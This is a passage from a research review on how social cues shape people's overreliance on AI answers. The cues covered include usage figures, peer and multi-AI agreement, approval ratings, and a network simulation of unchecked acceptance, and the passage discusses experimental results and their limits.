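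A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, because the language model may have learned the fact in training and attached a page that doesn't mention it. A supported claim can also be false if the page is wrong. Doctors had written marking criteria for every question, so Agnoli and colleagues could examine this directly. They found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported its statements and how the overview scored for accuracy and completeness.

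Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available accuracy points, about the same as the 39.2% earned by those with citations. Most of the lost points were for missing content, so these scores don't mean that 60% of what the overviews stated was wrong. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because uncited overviews tended to answer longer questions. Still, the presence of citations was almost no help in predicting an overview's accuracy in this sample. Among short, single questions, which are closer to ordinary searches, better-supported overviews tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.06.

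## Seeing that other people use an AI or agree with it

Seeing that other people use an AI can help someone choose a system but not judge a particular answer, whereas a peer's agreement is about one answer. Most experiments on these two cues used simple prediction programs, so applying their results to AI search requires some inference.

### Usage figures and the choice of an algorithm

Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, paid people to solve mazes against the clock and offered to sell them help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Information about other people's use of the algorithm affected whether participants bought its help more than information about its accuracy did.

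*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023) reports that one group in the maze experiment saw a usage figure of 54% and another saw 70%, and that both figures were persuasive. Judek notes that the sample was small and that, because the help cost money, buying it was not clearly the best choice.

The maze experiment gives some reason to doubt that usage cues make people complacent. Participants who adopted the algorithm without any information about it became less engaged in the task and performed worse, while those who adopted it after learning about other people's use were more engaged and performed better. But someone in a maze presumably finds out quickly when advice leads to a dead end, whereas the traveller won't find out until the airport.

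The best choice was clearer in Judek's own experiment. The 254 participants forecast ten prices of a stock, using a chart of a closely related stock as a guide, and earned up to $1.67 for accuracy. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or a computer program's would count towards this bonus. Everyone learned that the program had previously come within 10% of the actual price in 6 out of 10 cases. Half also learned that acceptance of the program had been low in an earlier survey, and the other half that it had been high.

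Of the people who learned that acceptance was low, 52% chose the program, compared with 65% of those who learned that it was high. The difference of 13 percentage points has a plausible range of about 1 to 25. As in Li and Aral's experiment with ratings, the published results compare a high figure with a low one, so they don't show whether the high figure attracted people or the low one put them off.

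In this case, people did better by following the crowd and using the program. Its forecasts were off by 8.6% on average, while people who relied on their own were off by 18.5%, and its users earned 83 cents in bonuses instead of 51. So if the high figure had any effect of its own, it reduced underreliance. The experiment could not have detected overreliance on individual answers, because people had to decide whether to accept all ten of the program's forecasts or none before seeing any of them.

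The two acceptance figures came from a pilot survey of only 29 people, whom Judek divided by how keen they were on using technology. In the keener half, 36% had chosen the program, compared with 71% in the other. Both figures were true and described the same program, so the difference between them did not reflect its quality. A company could similarly advertise the figure from its most favorable group of users.

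Judek contrasts these results with the maze experiment, in which even the lower figure was persuasive, possibly because 54% is still a majority, while 36% is not. Judek also suggests that women and people less keen on technology responded more to the acceptance figures, but the evidence is weak. High acceptance raised use of the program by 19 points among the less keen and by 11 among the rest, but with so few people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

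### Judging the mistakes of a widely used AI

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it make an error. Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of the unusual, in which case it should shrink as AI becomes common.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this idea in two studies with 1,199 people. In the first study, 594 people read about a college admissions test in which either a human officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. The story presented one method as the convention: 85% of the industry used it, it had been in place for ten years, and the system depended on it. Participants rated how serious and concerning the mistakes were, from 1 to 6.

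When human officers were the convention, people judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than the human's (5.01 versus 4.23). When algorithms were the convention, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people became harsher towards the human, while their view of the algorithm's mistakes barely changed. Making AI the convention may therefore make people harsher towards human mistakes more than it makes them lenient towards the AI's. The story also presented the convention as long-established and important to the system, so the effect of its popularity alone (the 85% figure) is unknown.

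In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked about regret instead. Their 245 participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and unsure how to write a market report. They were told that their colleagues or their manager usually asked either a senior analyst or an AI tool. In one version, the colleagues "usually ask an AI tool for advice on how to approach similar projects". Participants then read which source they had chosen in the story and that the client disliked the report, and rated their regret from 1 to 5.

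| What others at the firm usually do | Regret after using the AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a senior analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Ask an AI tool | 3.90 | 3.25 |

The averages combine the colleague and manager versions, which did not differ significantly. When the choice failed, using the AI added about 1.1 points of regret if others asked the analyst, but only about 0.65 if others used AI. The gap shrank mainly because people regretted using the AI less when others used it too. Their regret about asking the analyst was nearly the same in both cases.

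Kornowicz and colleagues modelled their consulting scenario on experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022), which they describe as finding a complete reversal, with people preferring algorithms to humans where algorithms were normal practice. In the earlier experiments, breaking with normal practice also mattered more than using an algorithm, but in the consulting scenario, using the AI added roughly three times as much regret as breaking with normal practice. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the questions or the settings may explain the difference, since the earlier experiments included medical decisions and sports tasks with money at stake.

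The maze and stock experiments measured real choices, while the admissions and consulting studies measured reactions to imagined events. Kornowicz and colleagues' participants did not make the imagined choice themselves. People who expect to regret an AI's mistake less may well check its answers less, but neither scenario study tested this.

### A peer's verdict beside the AI's

When the traveller's colleague reads the AI's paragraph and says it sounds right, the cue applies to one answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on cues of this kind. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with an AI's verdict beside every review. The AI was right about 15 reviews and wrong about five, judging by the reviewers' own star ratings. Participants earned a small bonus if they did well.

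The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's verdicts. Three other groups also saw a verdict from another worker on the same website, in the form "I think this review is Positive". These were real verdicts from a pool of 34 workers who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's opinion. The researchers chose the three workers who agreed with the AI most, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. The peer verdicts therefore matched the AI's on 77% of reviews in one group, 51% in another and 30% in the third.

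In all three groups, peers' verdicts reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. Even verdicts from the peers who agreed with the AI most often lowered acceptance of its wrong verdicts by 12 percentage points and raised rejection of its right ones by 6 points. Both effects were larger when peers disagreed with the AI more. Accuracy did not change detectably in any group.

The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. With the most agreeable peers, the average participant rejected about 0.6 more of the five wrong verdicts but also about 0.9 more of the 15 right ones. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. More generally, Lu and colleagues point out that second opinions are more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate.

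Participants can't have read the reviews closely. Each review was at least 280 words long, so there were more than 5,600 words to read, and the median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole experiment. The results therefore apply better to people who skim, as the traveller did, than to careful readers. The main statistical tests also treated each person's 20 decisions as if they came from 20 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

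### Agreement and disagreement

If a peer's agreement works as social proof, people should follow the AI more often when the peer agrees with it. Lu and colleagues examined this with a regression that accounted for differences between people and between reviews. The table shows their results for the most agreeable peers, converted into the chance that a typical participant would accept the AI's verdict on a typical review.

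| What the participant saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict only | 87% | 79% |
| A peer who agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| A peer who disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's agreement with the AI did not make people more likely to accept its verdict. When the AI was right, acceptance fell slightly, which could be due to chance, but when it was wrong, people accepted its verdict significantly less often. A peer's disagreement lowered acceptance much more, whether the AI was right or wrong.

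The peers' behaviour on other reviews may explain this odd result. Every group saw peers contradict the AI at least some of the time, and Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall level of agreement to estimate the AI's accuracy. If so, a peer's agreement on one review could have come too late to restore trust that earlier disagreements had damaged. Acceptance was also already high, so agreement had limited room to raise it. People might respond differently to a search engine that displayed only agreement, which these experiments don't test.

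Participants also relied less on the AI after disagreement that was almost uninformative. The peers least likely to agree with the AI backed 31% of its right verdicts and 27% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, disagreement from one of them lowered the chance that the AI was right only from 75% to 74%. The peers most likely to agree backed 82% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, so disagreement from one of them lowered the chance to 57%. Yet participants, who had no record of the peers' accuracy, reduced their reliance by similar amounts in both cases.

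The second experiment tested whether it matters that the second opinion comes from a person. Its 516 participants saw the AI's verdicts alone or with a second verdict from the peers who agreed with the AI most or least. Some believed the second verdict came from another worker and others believed it came from another AI model, but the same workers supplied it in both cases. The supposed source made no significant difference to overreliance, underreliance or accuracy.

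All four groups with second opinions relied on the AI less and wrongly rejected it more often than the group without them. Overreliance fell significantly in three of the four, and accuracy fell significantly in two. People responded much the same when the second opinion supposedly came from a machine, so the effect in these experiments seems to come from having a second verdict to compare with the first, rather than from a special respect for other people's opinions.

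### Asking for a second opinion

People who ask a colleague about an AI's answer usually already doubt it. In the third experiment, with 336 participants, a peer's verdict appeared only if people clicked a "Request" button. About a third of those with the button used it at least once. They used it slightly more often when the AI was wrong. For example, those with the most agreeable peers used it on 51% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 47% of its right ones. This difference could be due to chance, so people's doubts were at best a weak guide to the AI's errors.

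Across everyone who had the button, underreliance rose and accuracy did not change detectably. Lu and colleagues then looked only at people who had asked for an opinion, pairing each with a similar person from the group without second opinions. The 31 who asked the most agreeable peers accepted 47% of wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches. Neither their underreliance nor their accuracy (73% versus 69%) was significantly higher. Among the 44 who asked the least agreeable peers, overreliance was also lower than among their matches, but underreliance was higher.

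Asking for a peer's opinion may therefore be better than being shown one every time, if the peer is reasonably accurate. But this exploratory comparison included only a few people who chose to ask. They had less education and programming experience than those who never asked, and matching on such characteristics can't remove every difference between the groups. People who ask may be warier of AI, in which case they would have accepted fewer wrong verdicts even without seeing the peer's opinion.

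### Several AIs at once

The second opinion can also come from other AIs, as when the traveller asks three chatbots the same question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases, answering once before seeing the advice and again after. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. The AIs were simple prediction models, each right in 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o worded their explanations.

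Three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one in the income and dating tasks. For income, average accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. Five AIs produced no significant improvement over one in any task.

Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers panels of three and only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Majority right: switched to it, unanimous | Majority right: switched to it, one dissenter | Majority wrong: switched to it, unanimous | Majority wrong: switched to it, one dissenter |
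|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When all three AIs were wrong, participants gave up their own right answer most of the time, roughly twice as often as when one AI disagreed. But they were much more likely to correct their own mistakes when all three were right. Unanimity mainly made people more willing to accept advice, and there was little sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they even followed unanimous panels slightly more often when the panels were wrong, though unanimous errors were uncommon and these figures are rough.

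Following a unanimous panel was still generally sensible, because such panels were right more often than divided ones. In the reoffending and dating tasks, participants' accuracy on the unanimous cases rose after they saw the advice, even though overreliance also increased.

One dissenter also weakened the majority's influence in panels of five. In the reoffending task, people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% of the time when one dissented. In the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. In the income task, the drop was smaller, from 88% to 74%, and could be due to chance. A lone dissenter reduced conformity less here than one correct partner did in Asch's experiments.

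Participants' final answers were still more accurate than their first ones after a four-to-one split, but not after a three-to-two split. Their confidence also fell when the panel was almost evenly divided. Tsuchiya and Baba think participants found so much disagreement confusing, but the advice was also less useful, because a narrow majority is less likely to be right.

The researchers did not assign agreement at random. The AIs would tend to agree on clear-cut cases, so participants may have switched partly because a second look showed them the case was clear. Participants' comments suggest that the number of AIs also mattered. One participant reasoned by majority vote, while another wrote that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", which sounds more like normative influence. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style had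 no detectable effect on reliance.

*AI, Take the Wheel* found a similar benefit for teams answering questions with AI help when the AIs agreed with each other, which they did in 55% of 682 cases. Teams then switched to the AIs' answer more readily, rejected fewer right answers and were more accurate. This comparison was again between questions on which AIs happened to agree and those on which they did not.

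### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

The traveller has more reason to trust three chatbots that agree if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each chatbot is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If the three are copies of one model, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

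Real models probably share some errors and make others independently. Suppose that on half of the questions all three models repeat the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other half their errors are independent. A unanimous answer is then right 76% of the time. Adding two more models of the same kind lowers the figure to 74%. Five models seldom all agree when their errors are independent, so a unanimous answer from five is more likely than one from three to have come from the shared source.

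Language models can easily make the same errors because their training texts overlap and those that search the web may find the same pages. If an outdated travel blog ranks highly for the passport question, three chatbots may all repeat its mistake, and so may a colleague who asked one of them. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could create an "artificial majority" to steer users, because AIs are easy to copy.

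A second model can still help, especially when its answer differs from the first. If two chatbots give opposite answers about whether the passport is fine, at least one is wrong, and the traveller has a reason to check the embassy's website. This may partly explain why consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. When the answers match, the traveller can compare their sources. Two answers, one based on the embassy's information and the other on the airline's, are better evidence than five that cite the same blog.

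## When human endorsements do not change trust in machine answers

High ratings raised trust only slightly in Li and Aral's experiment, and in the film-review experiments a peer's agreement did not make people more willing to accept the AI's verdict. One possible reason is that people trust machines more than crowds. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that put the crowd in competition with the AI to see which had more influence.

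The traveller's case is different, because the 87% of users who found the paragraph helpful are endorsing the AI's answer. That case depends on transfer, meaning whether people's approval of an AI answer makes others trust that answer more. Someone could trust an AI more than a crowd and still trust it even more once the crowd approved of it. Comparing trust in an AI with trust in a crowd can't show whether this happens.

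### Trusting the machine over the crowd

The machine heuristic is the assumption that machines are objective and accurate. *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a negative form, in which people assume that machines are too simplistic for tasks that need nuance or empathy. A traveller who thinks machines are accurate may see no use for the 87%, since the machine, unlike the other users, has presumably processed the passport rules. If the traveller instead thinks machines are too simplistic, human approval could supply the judgment that the machine seems to lack.

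In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 US adults that either an AI or human fact-checkers had flagged social media posts as false. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, the same participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people better at piecing together evidence. These views offset each other, so overall trust was about equal, although a sample of this size could easily miss a small difference.

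*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments on counting, a task that seems to suit machines. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and estimated again. The only difference was whether the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

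In the first experiment, in which the advice was always correct, weight on advice was 0.11 higher for the algorithm than for the crowd. The gap was about 0.04 wider for hard photographs than for easy ones. In the second experiment, each participant received both kinds of advice on different photographs, and weight on advice was clearly higher for the algorithm only on the hard ones.

Crowds still influence people when a question is hard. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the increase for the algorithm's advice was slightly larger. A traveller who finds the passport question hard may therefore rely on both the AI and its rating.

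In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (over 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). So the preference for algorithms weakened when the advice was bad. But people can see from a photograph that an estimate is far too high, whereas a wrong paragraph about passports may look just like a right one.

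In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) put AI verdicts and signs of popularity on the same posts. Each of their 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each headline either no likes, shares and comments or a low, medium or high number of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, a second saw political-bias labels from the news service Ground News, a third saw those labels reversed, and a fourth saw neither verdicts nor labels.

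The numbers of likes, shares and comments had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy, whereas headlines that ChatGPT labelled accurate scored much higher than those it labelled inaccurate. Likes seem to have had little influence even without a competing AI verdict, because the test of likes covered all four groups and three of them saw no verdict. The comparison may also overstate the effect of ChatGPT's verdicts, because they presumably depended on the headlines, and those labelled accurate may have been more plausible to begin with.

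Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings more than ChatGPT's verdicts did, though ChatGPT had the larger effect on people's willingness to share the headlines. The likes were for the headlines, and participants weren't shown how many users agreed with ChatGPT, so this experiment doesn't test transfer either.

In 2022, Banas and colleagues examined conflicts between AI and crowdsourced fact-checks in *When Machine and Bandwagon Heuristics Compete*. According to Lan and colleagues' summary, which heuristic people use, bandwagon or machine, depends on whether the human and AI fact-checkers agree. If so, the source people follow in a conflict is weak evidence about the traveller, who sees an AI and a crowd that agree.

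In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment on news stories to compare the influence of an AI with that of individual peers. Participants judged each story one after another in sequences of 11, and each could see the earlier judgments. In two thirds of the sequences, they also saw an AI's verdict. The verdict had as much influence as about 3.5 peer judgments when people saw it after forming their own impression, and as much as about six when they saw it first, as they do with an AI answer in search.

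The AI therefore counted for more than any single peer, but not necessarily for more than a group of them. If the weights added up, seven peers who agreed with each other would outweigh an AI verdict that people had seen first. The model assumes this, so it can't show whether a peer's judgment counts for more or less when it matches the AI's.

There is also evidence that people can find a human source more credible. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people rated four short health texts in Polish on a five-point scale. The texts appeared as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, depending on the participant's group.

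| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People found false claims, such as the claim that drinking one's own urine is good for health, most credible when they appeared as forum posts. They found true claims about equally credible in every format, so the forum format made them worse at telling true claims from false ones. But the forum posts had voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise, and either could have caused the effect. The study used only two false texts, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other claims.

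### Answers that differ from user to user

A thumbs-up on an AI answer may refer to text that the next user never sees, whereas everyone who votes for a song has heard the same recording. The AI answer can change with the wording of the question, the user's nationality and the date. If a country changes its passport rule in June, votes from May may be for an answer that is no longer right.

The value of those votes depends on how far different versions of an answer tend to be right or wrong together. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and b the probability that the earlier version was right, given its rating. Let r be the correlation between the two versions, which is 1 if they are always right or wrong together and 0 if one tells us nothing about the other. If the rating depends only on the earlier version, the probability that the new version is right is

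p + r(b − p)

In the earlier example, 80% of all answers were right, but with a good rating system, 95% of the highly rated ones were. If r is 1, the reader of a new version can also be 95% confident. If r is 0.5, the figure falls to about 88%, and if r is 0, it falls to the original 80%.

Even small differences in how people word a question can affect whether the answer is accurate. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, some people's phrasing got them accurate figures and other people's did not, so approval from the first group would have misled the second.

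A search engine could reduce the problem by storing one answer to a common question and showing it to everyone. Answers with different wording can also agree in substance, since a model that has found the right passport rule can state it in many ways. For simple questions, r may be quite high.

This gives readers a reason to discount ratings, but it doesn't show that they do. Li and Aral's participants responded to ratings even though the ratings were for a whole topic. Many readers probably don't think about whether other users saw the same text. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that the voters had seen a different version, then checking whether the rating influenced that half less.

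### Doubts about the voters

Readers may also notice a rating but dismiss it because they suspect that someone bought the votes or think that the voters know nothing about the subject. Suspicion of vote-buying is one explanation for the lower trust in posts with thousands of retweets. In a national survey reported in *Journalistic interventions matter*, 1,003 US adults judged fact-checking labels from professionals to be more effective than labels from other users or algorithms.

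Readers may also distrust ratings from people who seem too different from them. Neo (2020) proposed that on contentious issues, people trust a rating of a factual message only if it fits their beliefs. If so, ratings would strengthen opinions more often than change them.

Some people distrust human sources. Lan and colleagues showed 506 people a conspiracy theory in the news and a fact-check debunking it. Among those inclined to believe in conspiracies, an AI fact-checker could strengthen the intention to correct the misinformation because it seemed objective. The researchers suggest that such people are mainly suspicious of humans. If so, telling them that many humans approve of an AI's answer might have no effect or even make the AI less appealing.

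But people may discount crowds less than they say they do. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) measured 102 people's confidence in misinformation on X before and after a fact-check. Crowdsourced fact-checks lowered confidence about as much as expert ones did, though the sample was too small to establish that the two are equal. A written fact-check can also persuade by its reasons, while an 87% rating gives none. Still, the result suggests that people don't ignore crowds altogether.

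### Opinions people already hold

Ratings have little effect on readers who have already made up their minds. In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, Ground News labels were persuasive when the headline matched a participant's politics, but much less so when it did not. ChatGPT's verdicts had a more even effect across political groups. Political loyalty may also help explain why likes made no difference, because partisans who distrust a hostile headline are unlikely to be swayed by its popularity.

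People's existing opinions can also limit an AI's influence. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), how much people believed misinformation after an AI had corrected it closely matched their earlier stance on the issue. Participants expected the AI to be right only about 70% of the time, which gave them an easy reason to dismiss the correction. The match doesn't prove that the correction failed, because if it had shifted everyone's beliefs by the same amount, the differences between people would have remained.

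The experiment didn't include endorsements from other people, so we don't know whether they would have made the correction harder to dismiss. They might have, by making the AI seem more than 70% accurate. But people who want to reject an answer could reject its rating on the same grounds.

Prior trust in AI can also determine whether people trust an answer, regardless of its rating. People who already trust a chatbot may not need a rating, and those who distrust it may not be reassured by a percentage from the company that makes it.

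### Peers and AI on the same headline

Peers should have more influence on questions about which people know little. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, chose 40 health headlines, half of them true, most of which people judged correctly only 50 to 60% of the time on their own. Participants saw how three, five or seven earlier participants had judged each headline. They also saw an opinion that the researchers had made up and attributed to an expert, and some groups saw an AI's verdict.

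In two experiments the AI was always right. It improved people's judgments whether the supposed expert had only claimed expertise or the researchers said they had verified it. The third experiment, in which 373 people made the final judgments, is more useful for studying overreliance. One group saw verdicts from an AI that was right 80% of the time, another from one that was right 55% of the time, and a third saw none. People's judgments improved when the AI's verdict was right and got worse when it was wrong.

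The table converts the regression results for the third experiment into estimated rates at which people accepted the AI's verdict.

| AI's verdict | Expert's opinion | Most peers agreed with the AI | Most peers disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with the AI | 82% | 47% |
| Right | Disagreed with the AI | 78% | 41% |
| Wrong | Agreed with the AI | 86% | 48% |
| Wrong | Disagreed with the AI | 77% | 34% |

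People were 35 to 43 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's verdict when most peers agreed with it than when most disagreed. The gap was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The expert's opinion changed acceptance by only 4 to 14 points.

The figures probably exaggerate the peers' influence, though. The researchers controlled the expert's opinion, but the peers' judgments were real. A headline that sounded true to the peers would often have sounded true to the next participant, even if that participant had ignored them. Everyone also saw peer judgments, so no group saw the AI's verdict alone. Much of the gap could come from disagreement reducing acceptance, as it did in the film-review experiments.

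Lu and colleagues also tested whether peers had less influence when they agreed with the AI. In the third experiment, a correct majority multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 8.7 when there was no AI verdict, but by only about 5.1 when a correct AI agreed with it. The pattern was the same in the other two experiments. The researchers suggest that participants discounted the peers' judgments because they realised the AI might have influenced them.

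If this is the explanation, people were being sensible, but the drop could have another cause. Without an AI, the peers' majority reflects how plausible a headline sounds, and that plausibility also directly affects the next participant's judgment. With an AI, the majority partly reflects the AI's verdict, so it would predict the next participant's judgment less well even if nobody consciously discounted it.

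The regression also measures this discount only where the AI and the peers were both right. It doesn't show whether people discount peers who agree with an AI's mistake, which is the case that matters for overreliance.

This experiment comes closer to a test of transfer than the contests do, because participants often saw peers and an AI agree. But these peers, like those in the film-review experiments, judged the material themselves and did not rate the AI's verdicts. Of the experiments described so far, only Li and Aral's showed people a crowd's approval of AI-generated answers. Lu and colleagues propose adding such "social proof" to AI labels, for example by displaying the share of people who agree with a label. They want to strengthen accurate labels, but the display could also strengthen wrong ones.

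### When an endorsement is most likely to work

An endorsement is probably most likely to raise trust when a reader has no firm opinion on the question and some doubt about the AI. Without an opinion, the reader has little reason to reject the crowd's view, and the doubt leaves room for trust to rise. Endorsements may work particularly well for questions that seem to need human experience. For example, someone who asks whether a hotel is quiet at night may think that 200 guests can know this but a language model can't.

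An endorsement should also be more persuasive if it is for the exact answer on the screen and comes from people with a reason to know. "212 people who made this trip with under six months on their passport say this was correct" avoids most of the objections to "87% of users found this helpful", because it is about accuracy and comes from relevant people who made the trip after reading the answer. If true, it would also be much better evidence. But readers can't tell whether it is true, so a false version might be just as persuasive.

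The traveller meets only some of these conditions. They don't know the passport rules and have no stake in either answer beyond wanting to go, so the 87% could influence them. But if they already trust the AI, they may start packing without considering the rating.

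## How visible acceptance spreads, and which displays reduce overreliance

If the traveller clicks the thumbs-up before going to pack, the click counts toward the figure that the next reader sees. That reader may take the figure as a reason to accept the answer without checking, and then click as well. This cycle can continue even if each person checks only a little less because others seem satisfied, then adds to that impression by clicking.

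In the informational cascades described earlier, people copy a judgement on one question, but in this loop they can also copy the habit of using AI answers without checking them. A colleague who sees the traveller do this for months may stop checking answers on quite different subjects.

### A simulation of unchecked acceptance

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated the loop with 400 artificial users who each faced 100 tasks. Users could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer first. Solving alone was worth the user's chance of success minus the effort. Accepting was worth the quality the user expected from the AI minus a penalty for using it. Verifying gave the user a chance to catch errors but took more effort. Users usually chose the option worth most to them.

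After each task, users updated their beliefs about how often the AI was right, partly right or wrong. Users who checked the answer learned the true result, while those who accepted it unchecked got weaker evidence that tended to make the AI look more accurate than it was. The traveller, for example, gets this weaker evidence by judging the paragraph before the flight.

Users could also learn from the results of their neighbours in a network. Biswas then added a social-proof term, so that the value of accepting became

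expected quality − cost + s × share of neighbours who accepted unchecked

The number s sets how strongly users respond to what others do. If s is 0.3 and all of a user's neighbours accept answers without checking them, the value of doing the same rises by 0.3, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance rose from about 0.30 without the social-proof term to about 0.51 with it, and the share of tasks on which users checked the answer fell from 29% to under 1%. Biswas scored each unchecked wrong answer as 1, each unchecked partly right answer as 0.5 and everything else as 0, then averaged over all tasks, so the overreliance score is not the share of wrong answers that users accepted.

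When users learned from their neighbours' results, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but average overreliance did not change because everyone's results came from the same AI and similar tasks. Average overreliance did change when users instead adopted their neighbours' opinions. It fell from 0.299 to 0.272 if the best-connected users started out the most wary.

This result comes from a model rather than from data on users. Biswas built social proof into the value of accepting, so the rise in acceptance follows from that assumption. The contrast with learning from results is more informative, because it suggests that hearing how the AI performed for other people does little harm compared with seeing that they don't check. The loop also requires people to know whether others checked. They can't learn that from an 87% approval rating, because readers who checked and readers who didn't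 click the same button.

### When a group could tip

Biswas also worked out a simpler version in which users either accept unchecked or are careful. If u is the share who accept unchecked, the group is in a steady state when

u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here c is how much more valuable being careful is than accepting when nobody else accepts unchecked, and su is the pull of people who accept unchecked. θ is how sharply people respond to a difference in value. σ converts the result into a share between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 50%.

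Take θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.30. If half the group accepts answers unchecked, the pull is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which cancels the advantage of being careful, so half will accept in the next round too. But this balance is unstable. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, 29% and 23% in the next three rounds and settles near 7%. If it starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, 71% and 77% and settles near 93%. Two groups of identical people can therefore end up with opposite habits because their starting shares differed.

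With these values of θ and s, a group has two stable states only if c is between about 0.26 and 0.34. Suppose a careful group gradually finds checking less worthwhile, so c falls. At 0.26, about 18% accept answers unchecked, but at 0.25 about 96% do. Raising c back to 0.30 would not restore the old habit, because 93% accepting unchecked is also a stable state there. Restoring it would require raising c above about 0.34.

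The full simulation showed no such lock-in. Groups reached the same end state whether they started out trusting the AI or wary of it, and checking declined smoothly as s increased. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, chance, and changes in trust over time. If real groups behave like the full simulation, overreliance should be easier to reverse than the equation implies, but also harder to notice as it builds.

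### Crowds that repeat one AI

Lu and colleagues' reanalysis of news-story sequences provides some evidence from people. The group's consensus was right about 54% of the time without an AI, but well under half the time when an AI gave a wrong verdict. The average participant gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own first impression, but about 20% gave it at least as much. Someone in that minority may repeat the AI's verdict, which then looks to the next participant like another human opinion.

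There is always a risk that readers will mistake an approval rating on an AI answer for independent support, because every voter has read the answer before voting. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose when people's judgments followed an AI's, to prevent this mistake.

Making people more independent of the AI also makes the group wrong more often when the AI is right. Suppose each person's own impression is right 70% of the time. If everyone defers to the AI, the group is right only when the AI is right. If everyone gives the AI less weight than their own impression, then in Lu and colleagues' model the group reaches the right verdict 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. Deferring gives more correct verdicts overall if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

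Their simulations suggest that giving different users verdicts from different AIs could avoid this trade-off. With AIs that were right 85% of the time, this raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%. But the simulation assumed that the AIs' errors were independent, which is unlikely for language models with similar training.

### Changing what users see

Biswas tested three remedies in a setting where unchecked use was visible and s was 0.3. The last column shows regret, the value users lost compared with making the best choice every time.

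| Change | Overreliance | Share verifying | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking made cheaper | not given | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social proof weakened by 40% | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking made visible | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier. But the comparison is uneven because users responded to visible checking with a strength of 1.0, over three times the strength of their response to visible acceptance. At lower strengths, visible checking led to only a partial recovery.

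The simulation also can't show whether checking leads people to reject right answers, because it assumes that checking never does. Real searchers can find a page that is wrong or out of date, which may be why visiting ordinary websites did not help Yazan and colleagues' participants.

### Hiding or delaying ratings

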